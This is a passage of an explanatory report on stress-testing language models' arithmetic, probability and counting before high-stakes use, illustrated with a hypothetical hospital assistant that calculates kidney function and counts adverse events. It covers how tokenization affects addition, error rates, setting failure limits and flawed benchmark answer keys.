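# Testing AI models for arithmetic, probability and data aggregation before high-stakes use

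## Why strong mathematical ability does not guarantee correct numbers

Numerical testing checks which calculations, probabilities and counts an AI model gets right, and how often, before anyone relies on them. The models discussed here are language models, which produce text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text so far. People ask them for drug doses, risk estimates and summaries of records, where a wrong figure can do harm.

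By late 2026 such systems had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, answering a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), included a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

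Language models can get sums wrong even when they can prove theorems, unlike people, who learn to add first. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers, and every model that worked without tools became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Among newer models, even Claude Fable 5 miscounts a long enough row of identical items, according to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026).

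Part of the explanation is that AI models can fail at a proof many times before anyone sees a successful one. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the fluid problem. If a single attempt at some problem had a 1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a proof checker could identify. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that it proved the right statement, then ran it through several independent checking programs. A model calculating a kidney-function figure for a patient's chart gets one attempt, and quite possibly nobody checks the result.

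### How a language model writes a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Unless it uses another program to calculate, it writes a number one token at a time, just as it writes a sentence. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models give each digit its own token, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, where a person would write 1,234,567. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, so no digits were left over.

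How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task of adding them. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single pass through its network. A model with single-digit tokens gets three passes, and each can use the digits already written. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition and varied only the splitting. The best digit-by-digit models got every held-out sum right, while the best whole-number models averaged 85%. The researchers attribute the difference to how the answer is split, regardless of how the question is split. Their training curves support this, but their table of best models supports it less well, since models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers reached 99%.

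Those small models wrote the units digit first. Ordinary text puts the leading digit first, but carries move from right to left. For example, 447 + 552 = 999, while 447 + 553 = 1,000, so changing the last digit of the question changes every digit of the answer. A model that answers without writing out any steps must therefore write the first digit before it has written anything about the units column, which determines that digit here.

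Chance also affects the model's output. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then draws one, a procedure called sampling (the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* has an illustrated account). A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and a temperature above 1 gives less probable tokens a better chance. At zero, the software takes the most probable token.

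*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives an example from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Partway through a number, after the characters "1,", the model gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" a probability of 0.7%. At temperature 1, about one answer in 140 would therefore contain 1,622 instead of 1,611. Counting only those two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 cuts that to one in 20,000, and a temperature of 2 raises it to nearly 8%. Both numbers look equally plausible to a reader, so if the one the model writes is wrong, it is a silent error, meaning a plausible wrong result with no sign that anything failed.

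Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the most probable token is wrong, a model at temperature zero will tend to repeat the same mistake. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) reports a mild version of this. The researchers asked several small medical models questions about children's hormone disorders, ten times each, and at a temperature of 0.3 one model, Diabetica-7B, was strongly consistent in its wrong answers.

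A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Graphics chips round off their intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which in turn depends on what else the chip is processing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, so it is largest when more than one token is plausible. A paper from Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server groups together. A hospital that rents a model over the internet cannot control this load.

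Some models have no working temperature control. Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A developer forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, includes an error message showing that a small version of GPT-5 accepts only the default value of 1. A tester therefore has to ask the same question several times and check how much the answers vary.

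### What reasoning mode and tools change

In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate work before it answers. For 447 + 553, it can start from the right-hand column, note each carry, and only then write 1,000. Each step is small and can use the results of earlier ones. This avoids much of the difficulty with leading digits, but the model writes more text and has more chances to make a mistake.

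Reasoning helps most when there is a running value to write down. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found no median gain in counting identical items, although the typical model produced 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a note such as "forty so far" is useless if nothing distinguishes the fortieth item from the forty-first. Three of the models did far better on tasks where they could name the running value and look it up again.

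Users cannot always choose whether a model reasons. OpenAI's developer documentation lists effort settings from "none" to "max", but GPT-6 Astra does not accept "none". Similarly, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 can run without reasoning, but Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cannot. Results for a model with reasoning off may have little bearing on a newer model that always reasons.

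The bigger change is tool use, where the model calls a calculator, runs code or queries a database instead of generating the figure itself. Ordinary software adds hundred-digit numbers exactly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short script and made far fewer errors. The remaining errors came when the model ran no code or miscopied the result.

A calculator also works on whatever numbers it receives. If the model enters a patient's weight in pounds where the formula needs kilograms, the result will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Testing therefore needs to cover not just the model but the whole system that will be used, known as the system under test: the model version, its instructions and settings, its tools, and the data it can reach.

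### Capability and reliability

A single success is enough to show that a system is capable of a task. Its reliability depends on how often it fails in use, which takes many trials to measure. Even a low failure rate makes an error likely over enough tasks. If a system gets each task right 99.9% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 tasks without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

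| Correct on each task | No errors in 100 tasks | No errors in 1,000 tasks | No errors in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repeated attempts make a system more likely to find a correct proof, because only one attempt has to pass the checker. But when every calculation has to be correct, each additional one makes a failure more likely.

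Real failures often cluster, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time on average, and all its errors involve patients whose weight is recorded in pounds. A ward that uses pounds will see errors constantly, while most wards will see none. Asking the question again will not help that ward, because the same input keeps producing the same failure.

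Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering to break reliability into parts. They ask whether a system gives the same result on repeated runs, whether it still performs well when the wording or data format changes, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how bad its failures are. They measure repeatability on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the measure tracks consistency rather than correctness. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They tested AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, so the finding does not directly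 give error rates for arithmetic.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so severity has to be measured separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If a model reports a kidney-function value of 62.4 as 62 or as 6.24, either might count as one wrong answer, but only 6.24 would lead to a badly wrong prescription.

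### Three families of numerical work

Arithmetic means calculating a determined result from given numbers, such as adding the tip to a restaurant bill and splitting it five ways. Probability means working out how likely something is. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and the same on Sunday, and the two days are independent, the chance of at least one wet day is 51%, not the 60% you might get by adding the two. Aggregation means combining many records into a count, total, average, ranking or distribution. For example, when someone totals a year's grocery spending from bank statements, most of the effort goes into deciding which payments belong and not missing any.

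The running example is a hypothetical AI assistant in a hospital. It uses arithmetic to calculate kidney function from a patient's details so that a doctor can set a drug dose. It states the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive test. It also reads patient notes and counts adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffered during treatment. It gives all three answers in the same fluent prose, so a doctor cannot tell from the tone which to double-check.

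The assistant is fictional, but the setting is realistic enough. Researchers already test small medical models on clinical questions, as in the study of hormone disorders, though testing a model is not the same as using it on a ward. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and Rabanser and colleagues list it among systems that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in deployment. That failure was about law rather than numbers, but the same chatbot could also give the public a miscalculated fee.

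### What a stress test is

An average score over typical questions measures how a system performs under ordinary conditions. A stress test deliberately searches for the conditions under which it fails. Aviation has long used such tests, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the testing of aircraft sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration. Equivalent conditions for a language model include longer numbers, unfamiliar layouts and misleading details.

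An average score can hide a type of problem that a model often gets wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on different kinds of addition. The versions scored 97–100% on sums where a carry runs through every digit, but 66–74% on sums that only look as if they involve a long chain of carries. On a test with equal numbers of each, the average would be about 84%, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. Intuition can also mislead testers about which sums are hard, since most people would have expected the long carries to be harder.

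Addition suits this kind of search because a computer can generate any number of questions and calculate every answer. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) makes that case using a tiny model trained on every two-digit sum. The training covered every rule for adding a single column, but the model still failed on three-digit sums. A test limited to two-digit sums would have missed this failure.

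Counting results depend just as much on the set-up. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models often miscounted a short list, while *The Position Curse* (2026) found that most models counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

A stress test deliberately over-represents hard cases, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in daily use. A stress test of the hospital assistant would include weights in pounds, blood results in an unfamiliar unit, and two notes by different nurses about the same fall. If the assistant counts that fall twice, the test has shown a weakness, but how often it causes errors in daily use depends on how often two nurses write up the same fall.

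## Stating what the system must do and how often it may fail

Testing the hospital assistant starts with a written statement of what counts as a correct answer and how many wrong ones the hospital will accept. A proposal such as "help doctors adjust doses for patients with weak kidneys" gives a tester nothing to check. A testable version might read:

> For an adult inpatient with a creatinine result from the past 24 hours, the assistant reports creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula, in millilitres per minute. If a value is missing or has conflicting entries, the assistant gives no figure and identifies that value. It gives a wrong answer to at most 1 request in 1,000.

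Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and its clearance is a standard measure of kidney function. The first sentence specifies the patients, the formula and the unit, so two people working separately should get the same answer. The answer key should state how much rounding to allow. The second sentence covers cases that have no correct figure, so that testers know whether to count declining to answer as a success or a failure.

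NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, advises outside testers to decide why they are testing and define what they are measuring before they choose any tests. The purpose can change which errors matter. In the network's example, one employer screening job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones.

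The same choice arises when the assistant counts adverse events. Suppose a ward had 100 adverse events last month. The assistant also lists 100, but 10 of the events it lists never happened, and it missed 10 real ones. The total is right, so a tester who graded only totals would pass the assistant. A safety team looking for patients who came to harm needs one limit on the share of real events missed and another on the share of listed events that are false.

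### Splitting each job into steps

Each of the assistant's three jobs involves finding the inputs, choosing a method, calculating, combining results and reporting them.

| Step | Kidney function | Probability of disease | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the inputs | Age, sex, weight, latest creatinine | Test result, accuracy of the test, how common the disease is in similar patients | Every note from the right wards and dates |
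| Choose the method | Which formula, and which weight to use if the patient is obese | How to update the probability after a positive result | What counts as harm, and when two notes describe one event |
| Calculate | Apply the formula | Apply the update | Count the events |
| Combine | Compare the figure with the dosing threshold | Take any second test into account | Add up wards or months |
| Report | Figure, unit and dose band | Probability, and the patients it applies to | Total, with the notes behind it |

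In the kidney job, an error at any step can make the answer wrong. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, in millilitres per minute, as (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine in milligrams per decilitre), multiplied by 0.85 for women. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2, it gives 35. If the hospital halves the dose of a drug when clearance is below 40, she should get the half dose.

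If the assistant uses her weight in pounds, 132, the formula gives 78. If it uses CKD-EPI, a newer formula that many laboratories apply automatically, the result is about 46. If it leaves out the 0.85, the result is 42. All three results look plausible and lead to a full dose. But if the assistant uses her creatinine in micromoles per litre, the other common unit, the result is 0.4, which any doctor would reject.

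A tester who sees only the final figure may not know which step to fix. NAAIMES recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately. For the kidney job, a tester can supply the correct age, weight and creatinine and check whether the assistant calculates properly, then supply a full patient record and check only which values it picks out. The tester still needs to run the whole job, because some errors arise between steps, such as a correct figure copied into the wrong patient's chart.

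Splitting the job into steps also shows how strict each step's limit must be. Errors add up over steps as they do over repeated tasks. If each of five steps independently fails 0.1% of the time, the whole job fails about 0.5% of the time. Limiting each step to 0.02% would keep the whole job within 0.1%, even if failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances.

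### Estimating the operating conditions

An error rate applies to a particular mix of inputs. The operating conditions are the kinds of input the system will receive in use and how often each occurs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) cites an international standard that includes operating conditions in its definition of reliability.

The hospital can estimate its operating conditions from past records. It might draw 1,000 random cases from last year in which a doctor adjusted a dose for kidney function, making sure the sample includes nights, weekends and every ward. For each case, it would record any features that could cause trouble, such as a missing weight, two weights that disagree or a creatinine result from before an operation.

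Random sampling is a poor way to find rare inputs. If 1 case in 1,000 has a weight in pounds, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none. The tester should also read old incident reports, ask pharmacists which patients worry them, and search the whole database for similar cases. If staff entered the unit, the tester can search for "lb" and count the weights in pounds instead of estimating how many there are.

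In rare cases, the assistant can apply the formula correctly and still give a dangerous result. When a patient's kidneys are failing quickly, creatinine takes time to build up in the blood, so the calculated clearance will be too high. The requirement has to cover such patients, perhaps by having the assistant withhold the figure and alert the doctor.

Once the hospital knows the mix, it can combine it with test results for each kind of input. The overall failure probability is the sum, over all kinds, of each one's share multiplied by its failure probability. Here is an invented example for 200 calculations a day, or 73,000 a year:

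| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure probability | Wrong results a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Two weights disagree | 2.9% | 1% | 21 |
| Weight in pounds | 0.1% | 40% | 29 |
| All requests | 100% | 0.08% | 57 |

The assistant meets its overall failure limit of 0.1%, but half of its wrong results come from a group of patients who account for only one request in a thousand. Each request for a patient in that group has a 40% chance of producing a wrong figure. If the hospital takes over a clinic that weighs patients in pounds, and the group's share of requests grows from 0.1% to 1%, the overall failure probability rises above 0.4% even though the assistant hasn't changed. It is safer to set a separate limit for each group that matters, as well as an overall limit.

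Past records also describe only how people worked before the assistant arrived. Doctors who used to phone a pharmacist about the most complicated patients may start asking the assistant instead, making its mix of questions harder. A trial period in which the assistant answers real requests but nobody acts on the answers would show some of this change. It might miss some too, because people may ask different questions once they trust the answers.

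### Fixing the system under test

The hospital should record every part of the system under test, including the software that displays the answer, and keep it unchanged, because a change to any part can change the error rate. If the record system starts sending weights without their units after an update, the assistant may begin to fail even though the model is the same.

Some vendors offer a model under both a dated version name and a general name that always points to the latest version. If the hospital uses the general name, it could test one model on Monday and be using another on Friday. The dated name fixes the version until the vendor retires it, and the hospital should budget for repeating the tests when that happens.

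Test settings can also make a system look better than it will be in use. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports a warning from US standards officials that more reasoning effort can inflate scores and that internet access can let a model look up the answers. If the hospital plans to run the assistant at low effort to get quick replies, a score at maximum effort is of little use.

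To find out the most a model can do, researchers can reasonably keep rewriting their instructions until it performs at its best. NAAIMES distinguishes this from measuring reliability, where the result has to reflect how the model would perform in practice. The hospital can improve the instructions as much as it likes during development, but the final test should use the version that doctors will get.

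### Setting the permitted failure probability

An error limit of 0.1% still allows 73 wrong results a year at 200 calculations a day (200 × 365 × 0.001), or about one every five days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of these errors someone catches and how the rest affect patients.

It helps to sort errors by what would happen if nobody caught them:

- A harmless error leaves the decision unchanged. The woman in the example gets the same half dose whether the assistant reports 35 or 37.
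- A correctable error leads to a wrong decision that staff can put right before it does lasting damage. For instance, a patient gets slightly too much of an antibiotic for a day, and the next blood test reveals the problem.
- A dangerous error could cause serious harm before anyone notices, such as a full dose of a blood thinner for someone who should have had half.

The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its class, so a tester also needs to know the drug and its threshold, as well as the correct and reported figures. Reporting 42 instead of 35 doubles the woman's dose, while reporting 130 instead of 110 for a healthy young man probably changes nothing.

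Suppose that 50 of the 73 errors are harmless, 18 are correctable and 5 are dangerous, and that a pharmacist checks every figure and catches 60% of each kind. About 29 errors then get past the check in a year: 20 harmless, 7 correctable and 2 dangerous. If a correctable error costs $500 in extra tests and staff time, and a dangerous one costs $50,000 in treatment, the correctable errors cost about $3,500 a year and the dangerous ones about $100,000. The 2 dangerous errors account for almost all the cost, even without counting the patients' suffering.

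The 60% catch rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. A pharmacist would certainly question a clearance of 0.4 but might well accept 78, so the catch rate is probably lowest for plausible errors. People also tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. The hospital could measure the rate by planting errors in practice cases, using the kinds the assistant actually makes. If pharmacists caught only 20% of dangerous errors, 4 a year would get through instead of 2.

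The hospital can also work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. If H is the number of dangerous errors a year that may get past the check, N the number of calculations a year and c the share of dangerous errors that the check catches, then the permitted probability of a dangerous error is

p = H ÷ (N × (1 − c)).

If the hospital will accept one such error in ten years, H is 0.1. With N at 73,000 and c at 0.6, p is about 1 in 292,000. This is nearly 300 times stricter than the limit of 1 in 1,000 for errors of all kinds, and far harder to demonstrate by testing, because the number of tests needed grows as the limit shrinks. It may be easier to change the system. The hospital could use ordinary software for the calculation, set the record system to flag any weight that has doubled since the last visit, or not use the assistant for the drugs where a wrong dose is most dangerous.

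The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet a reliability target for each level of failure severity before they enter service. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours, compared with one in 100,000 for a failure regulators class as major.

The researchers also suggest that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. That depends on how much effort checking takes. At 90%, the hospital assistant would produce 20 wrong figures a day, and a pharmacist would have to redo all 200 calculations to find them, in which case the assistant saves no work. An assistant that lists possible adverse events with a link to each note could be useful at the same accuracy, since a nurse can reject a false one in seconds. (The nurse would not see the events it missed.)

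Testers can also compare the system's failure rate with that of current practice. If pharmacists working alone make an error in 0.3% of calculations, a system that fails in 0.1% may be an improvement, as long as its errors are no more dangerous than theirs. NAAIMES similarly recommends using human scores to judge whether a result is strong or poor, and says testers should measure these scores carefully too.

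### What official documents require

Four official documents from the United States and the European Union cover this kind of testing or something close to it, but none specifies what failure probability a hospital should permit.

The closest thing to a testing manual is AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on benchmark evaluations, which are tests that software runs and grades automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It appears to still be a draft, since NIST's news list for the responsible centre showed no final version in early December. The practices are voluntary. According to Smith, they include documenting what a test measures and how people will use the result, matching the test to real use, reporting the uncertainty of each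 score, and not claiming more than the test supports. Testers choose the tasks and the pass mark.

The Princeton researchers praise the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on capability. It treats the number of times to repeat each question mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, whereas they want repetition to be a basic requirement. They found important errors that final accuracy scores did not reveal. In full records of AI agents handling simulated customer service, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

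NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers more than benchmarks. It describes how an organisation can design its own assessment of any AI system; TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Comments closed on 6 October, and this draft also appears not to be final. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, lists the framework's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". For the hospital, these would roughly mean agreeing on which errors matter, building the tests, running them, and working out what the results mean for use on the wards. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks counts this as a strength, because organisations can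 become very good at completing a checklist without assessing the right risk. However, a hospital following the procedure has to supply all the content itself, even if it has no testing experience.

US banks have had guidance on checking numerical models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance recommends a clear statement of purpose, testing as rigorous as the model's importance warrants, validation generally before first use, and monitoring afterwards. It also recommends that banks validate vendor products, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A hospital that rents a model may likewise have to validate it without seeing its code or data.

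However, SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, including language models, because it is new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums. A language model that adds up a customer's debts is therefore outside its scope, although the guidance tells banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools themselves. Even for the models it covers, each bank sets its own performance thresholds, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies behind SR 26-2, which include the OCC, plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

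Only the EU's AI Act creates a legal duty. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it for as long as they are in use. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those caused by people and other systems they interact with. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not specify what level is appropriate.

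The duty does not yet apply. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation delayed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules has until August 2028. The hospital assistant would probably belong to this second group, since EU law generally treats software that guides treatment as a medical device. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the law's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mostly delayed them.

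Until then, a hospital that wants an accuracy figure may have to ask the vendor for one. That figure will reflect the vendor's mix of test cases, which may differ from the hospital's.

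## Building test items and answer keys that can be trusted

A hospital that cannot get a useful accuracy figure from the vendor can use a public test or build its own. The obvious public test is MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024. Each question gives a patient note and asks for the result of one of 55 medical calculators, including creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula. A result from a formula counts as correct if it is within 5% of the value in the answer key. However, many values in the key were wrong, and much of the difficulty came from recalling formulas, which a hospital has no reason to ask of a model.

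### What MedCalc-Bench measured

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, March 2026) compared the code for all 55 calculators in the test with the original publications and guidelines, and found more than 20 errors. The code for CKD-EPI, the newer kidney formula, had the wrong constant for men. Another calculator multiplied where it should have divided. The code for a chronic illness score had "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it. The test has 20 questions for each calculator (*Medmarks*, 2026), so one error in the code can make up to 20 answers in the key wrong.

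Krohn-Grimberghe also looked into why models scored so badly. To answer a question, a model had to recall the formula, find the patient's values in the note and do the arithmetic. Doctors look formulas up, so Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's specification to the question. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the full set of 1,100 questions. Detailed instructions on how to work through the note added only half a point more.

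That left 198 wrong answers. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and other tools, solved 140 of those questions, which would bring the total correct to 94.7%. Of the remaining 58, Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 to the answer key or the grading and judged 10 too ambiguous to settle. Counting all 29 as correct gives 97.4%, so the estimated ceiling is about 95–97%.

By this estimate, recalling formulas accounts for about 30 points of the difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the right values for 3 to 5. The first figure is the most reliable because only the specification changed in that comparison. The other two are rough because GPT-5.2-Thinking may have both read the notes and calculated better, so the gap between the two models doesn't separate arithmetic from reading.

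The audit has other weak points. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone, over four weekends, with AI models helping to review the code and the medical sources. Both GLM models could run Python without being told to, and they ran in different software. GLM-4.6V may have used Python unnoticed on some questions, which would explain why it scored 51.9% without the formulas when the newer GLM-4.7 scored only 36.0%. The ceiling assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would have solved everything GLM-4.6V solved, but Krohn-Grimberghe ran it only on the failures. At least one listed error, the use of a liver score that now has a newer version, looks more like an overdue update. These problems cast little doubt on the main finding, since GLM-4.7 also improved greatly with the formulas, to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions.

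A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. MedCalc-Bench was presented as a test of medical calculation, but it largely tested memory. If a hospital puts the Cockcroft–Gault formula in the assistant's instructions, a score that depends on remembering the formula will be too low. A score on tidy questions that list every value would be too high, because those questions leave out the search through the notes. One MedCalc-Bench note describes a 51-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the outpatient value, which doubled his calculated creatinine clearance from 30 to 61.

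### Wrong answers in the key

MedCalc-Bench's key had a second source of errors. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the values from most notes before their scripts did the calculation, so a misread note led to a wrong answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. Other questions had no valid answer, such as one asking for a high-blood-sugar correction for a patient whose blood sugar was low.

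Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer without seeing the original, and generally accepted a result if at least four agreed. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed questions, and their results matched 20% of the original answers and 74% of the recomputed ones. The other 26% of recomputed answers may not all be wrong, because only one physician worked on each question and could have made a mistake.

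These errors made good models look worse than they were. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original key than against the recomputed one. Researchers have since corrected the dataset, and scores from different versions are not comparable. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses the corrected release throughout.

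The same problem affects tests that ask a model to turn a plain-English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used test, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of those they could check in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the answer key's query swapped latitude and longitude. In another, the question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the answer also counted kindergarten. After the researchers corrected 100 BIRD questions, the rankings of 16 systems shifted by up to nine places, and the system in seventh place moved to first.

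Two people independently wrote each answer in BIRD, and an expert reviewed the result. BIRD's creators ran another round of expert corrections in November 2025. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (*SALUS*, 2026) had found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 questions, and 47 of them remained after that round.

Grading can be too rigid even when the key is right. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) examined 81 failed tasks from a test in which AI agents load and reshape business data. They found that in 82.7% of these tasks, at least one fault lay with the test. An agent that gave a growth rate as 0.0441 failed because the key had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Others lost marks for listing rows in a different order. Fixing the grading and removing unreliable answers raised one agent's score from 22.66% to 32.51%.

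Most of these faults penalised correct answers, which wastes effort but doesn't endanger patients. A key that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous. If the hospital's key and its assistant both leave out the 0.85 factor for women, the assistant will pass every test while overstating women's clearance by 18%.

### Writing items and computing their answers

A template is a question with slots for names and numbers, from which software can generate thousands of test items. One for the kidney job might read:

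> [Name] is a [age]-year-old [woman/man] who weighs [weight] kg. Creatinine this morning was [creatinine] mg/dL. What is the creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula, in mL/min?

The tester sets a range for each slot, such as ages from 18 to 100 and creatinine from 0.4 to 8.0, using the hospital's records as a guide. The software draws values at random, rejects implausible combinations and rounds each value as it will appear in the question. It should save the seed, the number that starts the random draw, so that anyone can regenerate the same items.

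A second program then computes the answers from the rounded values. Suppose the software draws a creatinine of 1.416 for an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg, and prints it as 1.42. The unrounded value gives a clearance of 30.01, and the printed value gives 29.93. If a drug's dose changes at 30, a key computed from the unrounded value would have the wrong dose for the printed question.

Random draws rarely land this close to a threshold, so the tester should also work backwards from the threshold to choose inputs. For this woman, the formula simplifies to 42.5 ÷ creatinine. The software can use creatinine values from about 1.35 to 1.50 to get clearances on either side of 30.

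Next, a second person should program the same calculation from the original publication, without seeing the first program. The tester runs both programs on thousands of items and investigates every disagreement. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of the calculations behind radiotherapy and medical imaging, used nearly this procedure. Its two programs agreed on all 60,000 items to about fifteen significant figures. Writing the second program also exposed five questions that had more than one defensible answer, and Nusrat rewrote them.

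Even so, two faults got through. An AI coding assistant had written both programs and the specification they shared, so their agreement showed only that the code matched the specification. After testing 12 models, Nusrat read the professional report behind the questions on radiation shielding. One rule in the questions differed from the report's, and another left out a factor that the solver needed. Twelve answers that the grader had marked wrong had followed the report, including four of the nine "errors" made by the best four models.

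Experts should therefore check a sample of items against the sources. It helps if they work out their own answer before seeing the key, since it is easy to accept a plausible number without checking it. The sample should include every item on which the programs or earlier reviewers disagreed, plus a random selection of the rest, because two programs can make the same mistake. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks based on patient records, a panel of 11 physicians checked whether the instructions were clear, the medicine was sound, the grading was fair and the details matched the record.

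When experts still disagree, the question may have no single answer. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to work out 30 disputed columns of data independently, and pairs of engineers agreed only 58% of the time on average. The researchers dropped those columns. The hospital can drop or rewrite such questions. It should still keep some items that have no answer, such as one that depends on a patient's weight when none was recorded, and put "no figure" in the key.

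### Real and synthetic records

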